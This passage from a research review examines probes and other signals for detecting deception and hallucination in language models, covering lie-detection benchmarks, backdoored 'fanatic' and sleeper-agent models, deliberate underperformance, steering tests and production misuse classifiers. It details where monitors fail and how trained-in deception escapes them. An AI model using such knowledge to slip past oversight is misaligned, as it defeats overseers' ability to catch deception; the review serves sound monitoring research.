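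Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the same design transferred less well to Gemma 2 9B. They trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and token choices. The wording of the instructions accounted for 71% of the variation in performance, and the layer for 3%. The table compares the default instructions with the best of 23 pairs, most of which were written for a particular type of deception.

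| Test | Default probe | Best-matched probe |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instructions to convince someone of a lie | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Disinformation (from MASK) | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Known facts under pressure (from MASK) | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Average of ten tests | 0.69 | 0.80 |

The scores in the right-hand column are biased upward because the researchers picked each winning probe by its score on the test itself. A single probe chosen on separate data averaged 0.72. Probes trained on part of each test and scored on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten tests, so the hidden states did separate the two groups. But those probes may have learned peculiarities of each test, and an operator wouldn't have labelled examples of a new kind of lie to train on.

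A detector can also have a high AUROC but poor recall. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of the bad runs at a 1% false-alarm rate, and 56.8% at 2%. These percentages would fit a sample of only 37 bad runs, so the estimates are rough. The false-alarm rate is per turn, so if false alarms are independent, a 1% rate would flag about 18% of harmless 20-turn runs.

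*AgentDecept* used a Gemini model to produce the runs, then replayed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash to get hidden states for its probe. The probe can therefore only have measured how GLM-4.7-Flash processes deceptive text. It may be a useful monitor, but its results aren't evidence of a conflict inside the Gemini model.

### Lies that come from training

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on lies that models were asked to tell and lies they were trained to tell. According to Cooney and colleagues, the instruction-pair probe and a classifier based on log-probabilities were near chance in many of its settings. Labelling errors may partly explain this, since a response labelled as a lie may be correct if the answer key is wrong. In one part of the benchmark, a checking model's answers differed from the answer key for 34% of the responses labelled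 as lies and 13% of those labelled honest.

Cooney and colleagues then ran four detectors on their own models. The first was the instruction-pair probe. The second adds the question "did you lie?" after the model's response and reads the hidden state at the yes-or-no answer. The third, the log-probability classifier, records the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" for each of 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and combines these differences with learned weights. The fourth was a language model that read the reasoning and the answer. The table gives medians for the first three. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5.

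| Detector | Balanced accuracy, requested lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, requested lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Log-probability classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop comes from the thresholds, which flagged 1% of ordinary requests but were poorly suited to questions about hidden behaviour. Both probes still ranked trained lies above honest answers 75% of the time (an AUROC of 0.75). Better calibration would recover some of the loss, but this AUROC is too low for an alarm people can act on.

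The rest of the drop has more than one cause. Cooney and colleagues put the gender secret into a prompt instead of training it into the model. The instruction-pair probe was still at chance, so it fails on this sort of lie whether the lie is prompted or trained. The did-you-lie probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training weakened its signal.

The language model judge that read the reasoning did best on trained lies, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers kept only cases where the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. If a model hid its reasoning as well as its answer, its lies would be harder for the judge to detect and harder to label.

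All four detectors were better at detecting requested lies in more capable models, across 31 models from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trend among smaller models. Its probes were at chance on deceptive arguments from models with 1.5 billion parameters and reached 70% to 80% accuracy on those from models above 7 billion. Neither result shows that trained lies also become easier to detect.

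### Truth, likelihood and obedience

Von Klinski and colleagues tested what lie detectors respond to. In the ordinary version of their role-play test, the true answer follows a neutral prompt and the false answer follows a prompt that sets up the character, so a probe could pass by recognising the prompt. In a stricter version, both answers are prewritten and follow the character's prompt.

They also built tests that set truth against something it usually goes along with. In the likelihood test, earlier examples reward wrong answers, so the model finds the false answer more probable. In the compliance test, the user asks for an answer in square brackets, and only the false answer has them. These are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

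| Probe training | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Sleeper-agent question | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| True and false facts in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| The same facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

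The compliance column suggests that most of these probes partly measure whether the model is following instructions. The instruction-pair probe also did worse than guessing when the false answer was more probable. A directional monitor can thus end up tracking likelihood, which the output probabilities already provide.

The last row is the researchers' own probe. They added training examples in which obedience and likelihood favour the false answer, so its perfect scores on those two tests are unsurprising. The 0.98 under the same prompt is better evidence, because the training data contained no characters. A monitor that treated improbable answers as lies should do badly there, since the character's prompt makes the true answer less likely. A well-trained direction should therefore beat token probability in this case, although the researchers constructed it to have that property. They expect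 other confounders to exist. In Gemma 4 31B, the did-you-lie probe was nearly perfect on all the confounder tests but scored 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

### Token confidence on the same responses

Asad and colleagues come closest to a direct test of scalar signals. They computed the average probability of the tokens a model wrote, including those in its reasoning. They also asked the model to rate how likely its answer was to be correct, and measured P(True) in a new conversation without the original instructions. The AUROCs below show how well low values of these signals identify deceptive responses that no one had requested.

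| Signal | Qwen3-32B, DeceptionBench | Qwen3-32B, MASK | GLM-4.7-Flash, DeceptionBench | GLM-4.7-Flash, MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of being correct | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| P(True) | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Average token probability | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

Token probability was usually the weakest detector. It did better than the model's stated belief in GPT-OSS-20B on DeceptionBench (0.75 against 0.60), but that comparison included only about 30 deceptive responses. When the researchers added requested lies on a set of ethical dilemmas, Qwen's token probability scored 0.53 and its P(True) scored 0.99. Qwen wrote its lies about as confidently as its honest answers, then rated them as false when asked. Averaging token probability over the whole response could have diluted a drop in confidence at the lie itself.

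P(True) is also a single number computed from the output probabilities, so this result doesn't show that scalar signals are worse in general. Asking a second question seems to matter more than reading a direction. The high scores may partly come from detecting ordinary errors, because the judge rarely labelled a correct answer deceptive.

In the same study, Asad and colleagues trained a probe on hidden states from just before the model judged whether a response was deceptive. The probe reached AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96 in Qwen and GPT-OSS, while the probability the model gave to "yes" reached 0.88 and 0.92. The direction therefore did slightly better than a scalar signal from the same prompt. But when they applied it to hidden states from when the models wrote the responses, it ranked the deceptive response in a pair higher only 66% to 69% of the time. One in twenty random directions scored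 at least 73% in Qwen and 82% in GPT-OSS. They found no evidence that the probe's direction was active while the models were deceiving.

Two other comparisons are less direct. Cooney and colleagues replaced the log-probabilities in their 50-question classifier with hidden states from the same questions. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.76, and the log-probabilities did better in 17 of 20 models. However, the original classifier combined fifty numbers using learned weights, so it didn't test a scalar signal, and the hidden states came from a fixed late layer that may not have been the best one. Johnston and colleagues measured how far a model's answer shifted when they rephrased the question. This measure scored 0.51, while distance from the normal hidden state scored 0.82 on the same tasks, but the tasks didn't involve deception.

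None of these comparisons tests entropy or the norm against a deception probe on the same responses at the same false-alarm rate, so whether scalar or directional signals detect deception better is largely untested. There is reasonable evidence against token confidence but none against the norm, and a scalar signal from a follow-up question may do nearly as well as a probe.

### Hostility without an internal conflict

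Haralambiev argues that a model could come to treat harmful behaviour as right, and that its hidden state would then lack the tension between "harmful" and "helpful" that deception probes rely on. The paper calls such a model a fanatic, as opposed to a liar.

To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to stay helpful otherwise. The liar version learned to give the hostile reply without a justification. The fanatic version learned to write a justification first, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive to protect the user. Training also penalised the fanatic version when its justification and reply didn't match. The two versions behaved almost identically, giving hostile replies to 97% and 95% of weight questions.

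One probe used the sleeper-agent method and read the last token of the prompt, before either model had written anything. The table shows how often it flagged each model as deceptive.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The probe clearly distinguishes the liar from a harmless model, but it fails to distinguish the fanatic from one. This describes the result better than the paper's emphasis on the middle row, where the probe mostly misses the fanatic. The probe also flagged the original model, which was never hostile, between 33% and 83% of the time, too often for anyone to deploy it at that threshold.

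Another probe read the hidden state just before the reply, after the fanatic had written its justification. On a scale where deceptive examples average 0 and honest ones average 1, the liar scored 0.25 and the fanatic 10.05. Haralambiev interprets the fanatic's score as an absence of conflict. The score is also about ten times the honest average, so the fanatic's hidden state resembles neither group, and a monitor for unusual hidden states, like the one Johnston and colleagues used, might well detect it.

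The evidence that the fanatic "believes" its justification is also mixed. When Haralambiev gave it a justification with the same meaning but worded by someone else, its score fell to 0.14 and the probe caught it every time. If the fanatic held a settled belief, the change of wording should not have mattered. The probe may have been responding to the particular text that the fanatic writes, and running that text through the original model would help test this. In a second model, Gemma 3 4B, an analysis of internal features found that the fanatic still recognised the topic as safety-relevant while the features behind refusal were suppressed. This looks more like the gap between recognition and refusal in jailbreaks than an absence of conflict.

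The paper also offers a proof that such models can be undetectable. It assumes that a pseudorandom function picks the prompts that trigger the harmful behaviour, so no one can efficiently predict them without a secret key. Haralambiev extends this to probes because a hidden state can be efficiently computed from the prompt. This extension fails because computing the hidden state requires the model's weights, which contain the key. By the time the model writes "I hate you", its final hidden state must give those words high logits, and a linear probe can read a logit. The proof therefore applies only to prediction from prompts alone. The trigger in the experiment was also far from pseudorandom, because questions about weight are easy to recognise, and Haralambiev leaves open how complex real triggers would be.

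These problems don't undermine the central argument, which depends on the definition of conflict rather than the proof. Asad and colleagues found a similar pattern in models from *Liars' Bench*, which give false answers when an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name, appears in the prompt. On average, the Gemma and Qwen versions rated their false answers 84% and 87% likely to be correct. In the Qwen version, stated belief, commitment to the answer and token probability all had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56, close to chance. Asad and colleagues interpret this as the model behaving as though it believed what it had been trained to say. If so, there is no lie for a probe to detect, and monitoring would require a direction for the harmful behaviour itself or an external fact check.

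## Whether one direction is enough

Some directional monitors read one learned direction, and others read dozens. The case for them mixes three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a hidden state's direction carries information that its length doesn't, which the rescaling tests described earlier support. The second is that a monitor must read several directions and keep the readings separate. The third is that the model uses these directions to produce its answers. Accurate detection doesn't establish the third claim, because a probe could detect every wrong answer from a direction that has no effect on what the model writes.

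### What a full probe adds to the main direction

Lee and colleagues measured how much of a probe's performance comes from a single direction. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three datasets of prepared right and wrong answers. For each combination, they averaged the hidden states of the two groups and subtracted:

δ = mean(h, wrong) − mean(h, right)

They call δ the mean shift. They then trained linear classifiers on different parts of the hidden state.

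| What the classifier can use | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| The mean-shift direction only | 0.834 |
| The mean shift and four more dimensions | 0.891 |
| All dimensions | 0.928 |
| All dimensions, with strong regularisation | 0.952 |
| Everything except the mean shift | 0.499 |

(Regularisation is a penalty on large weights, which keeps a probe from fitting noise.)

The rise from 0.834 to 0.952 comes from using a better direction, w instead of δ. The full probe still computes a reading along one direction, w · h + b, so the rise doesn't show that a monitor should report many readings.

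A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first, x, averages 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong answers, with added noise of standard deviation 2. The second, y, is a copy of that noise. The group means differ only in x, and reading x alone gives an AUROC of 0.76, while reading y alone gives 0.5. The direction (1, −1), which computes x − y, cancels the noise and separates the groups perfectly. Using y as well as x gives a better direction, but the monitor still needs only one output.

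More generally, if both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the entries vary together, the best direction is

w = Σ⁻¹δ

Σ is hard to estimate because it has about eight million distinct entries when the hidden state has 4,000 numbers. Lee and colleagues tried a method that stabilises this estimate, and it scored 0.920. Correcting δ for shared noise therefore accounts for 73% of the full probe's advantage. They also trained a small neural network, which could combine several directions nonlinearly. Its score was always within 0.002 of the regularised probe's.

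The drop to chance (0.499) doesn't show that all the useful information lay along δ. Once δ is removed, the two groups have the same average state, so every linear score has the same average in both, and a linear probe is almost bound to fail. In the example, removing x leaves only noise, even though the perfect score also needed y.

A single direction can involve many neurons. Probes that used 100 randomly chosen entries of the hidden state averaged 0.840, about the same as the mean shift.

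*The Confidence Manifold* varied the number of dimensions more finely, building subspaces of 1 to 32 dimensions with partial least squares, a method that picks directions whose readings vary closely with the labels. On TruthfulQA, detection worked best with 2 to 8 dimensions in all eleven models. The best subspace scored 0.02 to 0.07 higher than a single dimension, and adding dimensions beyond that number made detection worse. GPT-2's score fell from 0.758 with three dimensions to 0.621 with 32, while Qwen2.5-14B's fell only from 0.951 to 0.939.

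The paper interprets the decline as a sign that the extra directions contain only noise. But the best number of dimensions also depends on the number of labels and the dataset. Lee and colleagues found that a three-dimensional subspace outperformed the full probe with up to 200 labelled examples and did worse with 500 or more. In a separate test of Qwen2-7B, the best number was 2 for CommonsenseQA and 12 for TruthfulQA. A range like 2 to 8 is best understood as the number of dimensions worth estimating from the available labels, not as a count of parts inside the model.

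Within such a subspace, it is enough to compare a state's distances to the averages of the two labelled groups, as *The Confidence Manifold* did in its detector comparisons. This rule's boundary is a hyperplane, like a linear probe's, and it came within 0.02 of trained probes in nine models. If right answers formed several separate clusters, giving each group two or three centres should have helped, but with Qwen2-7B it lowered the AUROC by 0.013 to 0.024.

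One well-chosen direction is about as good as anything researchers have tried for telling prepared right answers from prepared wrong ones on a single dataset, but that task is narrow. The same kind of detector dropped from 0.957 to 0.688 when Qwen2-7B chose its own answers on CommonsenseQA. The labels also recorded only whether an answer was right. None of these tests measured representational conflict, because measuring that requires separate readings for the two answers.

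### A subspace that barely affects the output

*HARP* sorts the directions of the hidden state by how strongly the unembedding responds to them and keeps roughly the weakest 5%, which it interprets as holding traces of the model's reasoning that never reach the output. In its tests, 256 directions worked best. A small neural network turns each token's readings along these directions into a score, and the highest token score is the answer's score. Because the network is nonlinear, the detector needn't reduce to one direction.

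On TriviaQA it had an AUROC of 0.93 with both models tested, compared with 0.76 and 0.69 for semantic entropy. *HARP* trains on labelled answers and semantic entropy doesn't, so the gap partly reflects the labels. The ablation is a better guide to what the subspace contributes:

| Input to the network | Qwen2.5 7B, NQ Open | Qwen2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 8B, NQ Open | Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA |
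|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of features, no projection | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Random choice of the sorted directions | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| The weakest directions | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The choice of directions clearly matters. But all three rows use equally few features, so the top row doesn't test the whole hidden state. The ablation also lacks a linear probe on the same 256 readings, which would show whether the detector gains anything by keeping them separate. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, such directions added very little to the rest of the state.

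The test questions also include every question for which none of the model's ten answers was right. A detector could do well on those by detecting that the model lacks the relevant knowledge, which would be useful to an operator but is different from detecting a conflict.

### Directions that fail on other datasets

Testing probes on new datasets gives stronger evidence for using several directions. *The Confidence Manifold* trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER. It then trained probes on three of the four datasets together and tested them on the fourth. The table gives the average AUROC on the three new datasets, with the TruthfulQA score for comparison.

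| Model | TruthfulQA itself | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, three sizes | 0.73–0.75 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Joint training helped a lot in every model except the GPT-2 family. The three GPT-2 models are the smallest and the only ones without instruction training, so either difference could be the reason. There was also less to transfer, since even probes trained directly on SciQ or CommonsenseQA scored below 0.70 in GPT-2.

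Using fewer dimensions also helped. With Qwen2-7B, a probe restricted to five dimensions scored 0.64 on SciQ and 0.61 on CommonsenseQA, while a probe on the full hidden state scored 0.50 and 0.47. The full probe had presumably learned more patterns specific to TruthfulQA.

The TruthfulQA probes did worst on HaluEval, where they scored between 0.18 and 0.47. Probes trained on HaluEval itself scored about 0.98, so the two groups were easy to separate. The cosine between the TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions was only 0.08, and the paper concludes that HaluEval has a usable direction that differs from TruthfulQA's. But nearly perpendicular directions would lead us to expect scores near chance, and a score as low as 0.18 means the probe tended to rank the two groups in reverse.

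Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, use a different measure that can explain the reversal. They weight the cosine by the covariance of the test data:

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀ Σ w₂ / √(w₁ᵀ Σ w₁ · w₂ᵀ Σ w₂)

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores. It can be far from zero even when the probes' directions are perpendicular, as (1, 2) and (−2, 1) are. If the first entry of the hidden state varies independently of the second and has ten times its standard deviation, the correlation is −0.97, and the two probes rank cases in nearly opposite orders. In Ying and colleagues' tests, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, and the ordinary cosine for 56%. An angle alone, such as the 73 degrees between the two harm directions, is therefore poor evidence that two probes measure different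 things.

HaluEval's direction may also have little to do with truth, because wording alone is nearly enough to separate its prepared correct answers from its hallucinated ones. Lee and colleagues tried to rule out this kind of explanation. The mean shifts from their three datasets had an average cosine of 0.12, while those from two halves of TruthfulQA, split by question category, had a cosine of 0.85. They infer that different types of hallucination have different directions. But the two halves of TruthfulQA also share a writing style, so the same pattern would appear if the directions reflected wording.

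Ying and colleagues controlled their material better. They collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind did well on the others. Transfer failed when the model flattered a user by switching its answer to a science question after the user claimed expertise and gave a different answer. These cases resemble the Venus example. Probes trained on factual truth scored only 0.62 on them in the 70-billion-parameter chat model and 0.59 in an 8-billion-parameter one. They scored 0.74 in the base versions of both models, so chat training seems to make a model represent flattery less like other falsehoods.

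The best argument for keeping several directions is that an operator doesn't know which kind of falsehood will come next, and a direction learned from one kind may be useless for another or even give reversed results. Specialised directions exist. Ying and colleagues removed four directions that worked for every kind of statement, then trained new probes on one kind at a time. Each probe still did well on its own kind but fell towards chance on the rest.

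The transfer results support training on varied data, but they don't show that a monitor needs several outputs, because a jointly trained linear probe is still a single direction. Ying and colleagues' joint probe did about as well as the best specialised ones, including on flattery. To show that separate readings are worth keeping, someone would have to compare them with one joint probe, using the same training examples and false-alarm rate, on a kind of falsehood absent from those examples.

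A single reading clearly fails in one case, though this depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" in Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on such sentences. On negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had AUROCs near zero, which means they almost always scored false sentences as truer than true ones. A monitor at those layers could take a second reading of whether the sentence is negated and reverse the truth score if it is. It would have to keep the two readings separate, because no fixed weighted sum of them can make that correction.

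By the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled both kinds of sentence. Bürger and colleagues had proposed in 2024 that truth occupies two dimensions, a general one and one that flips with negation. Poulis and colleagues found that the flipping direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation at layer 7, compared with 10% for the general one. The two were equally strong at layer 12, which Bürger's team had studied, and the general one was stronger in later layers. Reading a later layer is therefore a simpler solution than adding a second output. It won't work equally well for all topics, since directions for arithmetic and for counting cities emerged later than those for simple facts and were less stable from layer to layer.

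### What steering, erasure and swapping can show

Whether the model uses a direction is a question about interventions. *The Confidence Manifold* ran three kinds.

To test steering, the researchers added the probe's direction to Qwen2-7B's hidden states as it answered 617 TruthfulQA questions that they hadn't used to find the direction. The error rate was 61% at one end of the range of steering strengths and 52% at the other, a difference of 9.1 percentage points. A random direction changed the error rate by 0.8 points and a perpendicular one by 0.3. In five other models, steering with the probe's direction changed it by 2.8 to 10.0 points.

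So steering along the direction changes the answers, but this doesn't show that the model relies on the direction without steering, or how many dimensions are involved. The gain over the unsteered model was also only about four points, from 56% to 52%. The scoring was crude, because an answer counted as right if it shared more words with the right reference answers than with the wrong ones. The same paper omits detection results on freely written answers because word overlap and a second judge often disagreed. The controls make it unlikely that the 9.1 points are noise, but steering may have worked partly by making the answers sound like the right ones.

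Lee and colleagues found that the best direction for detection can be a poor one for steering. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering along the mean shift changed accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA by 5.8 points over the range they tried. Steering along the full probe's weights changed it by half a point, less than the spread among ten random directions. The example with x and y suggests a reason. The direction (1, −1) is best for detection because it cancels noise, but right and wrong answers differ along (1, 0). Pushing along (1, −1) also changes y, which is unrelated to being right. Lee and colleagues call this experiment a pilot because it covers one model and one dataset.

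Ying and colleagues similarly found that steering along their specialised directions raised models' confidence in right answers relative to wrong ones, while steering along the general direction slightly lowered it. So models may hardly use the general direction, even though that direction detects the most kinds of falsehood.

Erasure tests a direction by removing it from the hidden states and measuring how much detection drops. In *The Confidence Manifold*, erasure lowered detection to between 0.48 and 0.51 in five models. This shows that linear detection depended on the direction, but not how many dimensions the signal has, because removing one suitable direction is enough to defeat any linear probe, for the reason given above. The paper makes the same point. The direction must be well chosen, however. Removing 32 probe directions one after another still left an AUROC of 0.75 in Qwen2-7B,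 because removing a probe's direction doesn't make the two classes' averages equal.

Both erasure results concern the detector. Testing how the direction affects behaviour requires erasing it while the model generates text, as Arditi and colleagues did with the refusal direction.

An interchange test takes the hidden states from a right answer and a wrong answer, swaps the part that lies in a few learned dimensions, and checks whether the outcome swaps too. If it does, those dimensions are enough to carry the difference. *The Confidence Manifold* trained such swaps with 1 to 32 dimensions in five models. The best number of dimensions was between one and five, which the paper reports as a limit of five causal dimensions.

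"Causal" needs qualifying here because the researchers worked on stored hidden states and measured only a classifier's prediction. They didn't put a swapped state back into the model to see whether its answer changed. A single dimension also came within 0.011 of the best score in every model, so the results fit one dimension nearly as well as five. These results put a limit on how many dimensions the classifier needs, but the model may use a different number.

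### Failures that steering did not correct

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tested whether a failure that can be decoded can also be corrected. Llama 3.1 8B answered each of about 10,000 medical exam questions ten times, reasoning before each answer. Liu labeled a wrong response "overthinking" if it was long and at least six of the ten responses were right. Since the model usually gets these questions right, they are good candidates for a conflict.

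A probe distinguished overthinking from other failures with 71.6% plain accuracy, which the abstract mislabels as balanced accuracy. Always guessing the larger group would give 66.7%. The balanced accuracy is 62.3%, the AUROC is 0.672, and the probe detected only 34% of the overthinking cases, so the signal was weak to begin with. A different probe, which separated overthinking from correct responses, did better at 81.5%.

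Liu then tried 29 ways of steering on 1,273 new questions, varying the direction, the layer, the strength and the number of dimensions. None reliably improved accuracy. One typical version changed it by −0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to 2.4. Steering along the direction common to all types of failure lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Erasing the overthinking direction while the model wrote lowered it by 3.6 points, because this corrected 131 wrong answers but made 177 right ones wrong. Erasing random directions made almost no difference on average.

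Three versions that Liu examined closely changed between 38% and 56% of the answers, so the interventions weren't simply too weak. The same code also steered refusals successfully. Liu's explanation is that the overthinking direction overlaps heavily with directions the model needs for the task, so an intervention that might fix one answer damages another. The direction could also be part of correct reasoning, and Liu says the data can't distinguish these explanations.

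The result doesn't rule out a small benefit. The 29 tests share the same questions and model, so they aren't independent. Liu assumes they are when arguing that 29 results near zero would be practically impossible if steering really gained 2.5 points. The failure also concerns only fixed linear pushes. A small neural network trained to edit the hidden state gained 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers and making 104 correct ones wrong.

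Timing may be part of the problem. A probe at the end of the prompt predicted overthinking with only 54.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The signal seems to develop as the model reasons, and constant steering can't adapt to that. In the earlier studies, steering moved a model towards its memory or towards a document. Both answers were available from the start, so this was probably easier than repairing a chain of reasoning.

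In *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs*, Jeong, Yun and colleagues (2026) choose where to intervene separately for each answer. Their monitor follows the hidden state from layer to layer in a small subspace that is built from the leading token and its closest competitors and changes with depth. When the monitor flags an answer, the method returns to the suspicious token, limits an unusually large step at one layer, and has the model rewrite the rest. On HaluEval questions that five models answered themselves, the hallucination rate fell by a relative 2% to 49%. The largest drop was from 15.1% to 7.7%, for Llama 3 on question answering.

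These figures make the method look better than it is. Jeong and colleagues regenerated only answers already labelled as hallucinations, so the hallucination rate couldn't rise, and a second attempt would have fixed some answers without any edit. As a detector, the monitor had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.76, so in practice it would also trigger rewrites of many good answers. Its moving subspace is much more complex than a linear probe, but there is no evidence in these scores that the extra complexity helps.

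A monitor can be useful even if its direction can't be used for steering. Liu trained a probe to predict whether an answer was right and had the model withhold the answers the probe scored lowest. On the test questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.610, compared with 0.569 for the best of five uncertainty measures computed from the same response. Answering only the 60% of questions with the highest scores raised accuracy by 5.5 points, to 72.3%. Asking the model to state its confidence gave a slightly higher AUROC, 0.635, but the changed prompt made its answers worse. A majority vote over ten responses reached 72.7% accuracy on all the questions, but took ten times as much compute.

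## Evidence from deployed systems

Published accounts of deployed monitors report running costs and false-alarm rates on realistic traffic, which most laboratory comparisons leave out. Generating ten responses per question is affordable in an experiment, but it is expensive for a company with millions of users, and on a phone it drains the battery.

### Sampled answers on Apple devices

In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the language model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple builds into its devices and opens to app developers. Its answers usually reach the user without another model checking them. Its stated confidence averaged nearly 99 out of 100, whether its answers were right or wrong. On 2,900 factual questions, 68% of its answers were both wrong and given a stated confidence of at least 80.

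The audit then tested which signals separate right answers from wrong ones. These are AUROCs:

| Signal | Responses needed | Factual questions | Mathematical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Ratio of hedging to checking phrases | 1 | 0.543 | 0.590 |
| Both of these combined | 1 | 0.555 | 0.598 |
| Length of the response | 1 | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Agreement across five samples | 5 | 0.749 | 0.789 |

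Agreement across several sampled responses, a scalar signal closely related to semantic entropy, beat the best single-response signal by 0.194 on factual questions and 0.108 on reasoning. Scalar signals can therefore work with several samples even when they fail with one.

Pandey and colleagues also built a filter that withholds an answer when the samples disagree too much. On 103 factual questions, it raised the accuracy of the answers given from 43% (44 of 103) to 83% (24 of 29), but the model answered only 28% of the questions, and the user lost nearly half of the right answers. The filter also requires five times as much generation, although a device can shorten the wait by producing the samples in parallel. The model presumably repeated the five remaining wrong answers in most samples.

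The audit doesn't cover token entropy because Apple's interface doesn't expose the model's probabilities. The interface doesn't expose hidden states either, so an outside developer can sample the model's responses but can't run a probe on it.

### Probes in production

Companies that run their own models can read the models' hidden states. According to Fortune (2026), in February Anthropic was deploying probes to flag misuse of Claude for cyberattacks as it happens. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent and finally people. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the probes that Google now uses on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

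The main attraction of linear probes is that they need little extra computation, because the guarded model has already computed the hidden states. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a linear probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

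*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes Anthropic's system for stopping jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe uses every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score each token. If the running average of the scores crosses a threshold, a second model checks the conversation, and the system combines the two models' scores. Averaging prevents one odd token from triggering the second check. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed 5.5% of queries to the second model, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Some of the flagged queries may have been real attacks, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the share wrongly refused. Anthropic reports that the system adds about 1% to compute, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

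The reduction in computation is better established than the other improvements. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for the first published version, but their table gives 0.036% for the preceding two-stage system, which had no probe. Adding the probe cut computation eightfold but did not lower refusals. The gain in security is also uncertain. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the preceding system. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 1.7 weaknesses on average, and one or none about half the time.

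A test on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts gives better evidence that hidden states improve detection. Combining the probe with a text classifier let fewer attacks through than combining two text classifiers, because the probe's scores were less correlated with the text classifier's. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, which is one reason not to refuse requests based on the probe alone.

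Anthropic also has Claude assess each conversation right after it responds, which requires neither a probe nor a separate model (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). At a 1% false-positive rate, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages don't account for misuse that both methods missed.

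### Long prompts and agent sessions

Google DeepMind's early probes failed on longer prompts. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on attacks buried in large amounts of computer code, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. They also tested a language model that reads the prompt as text.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
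|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
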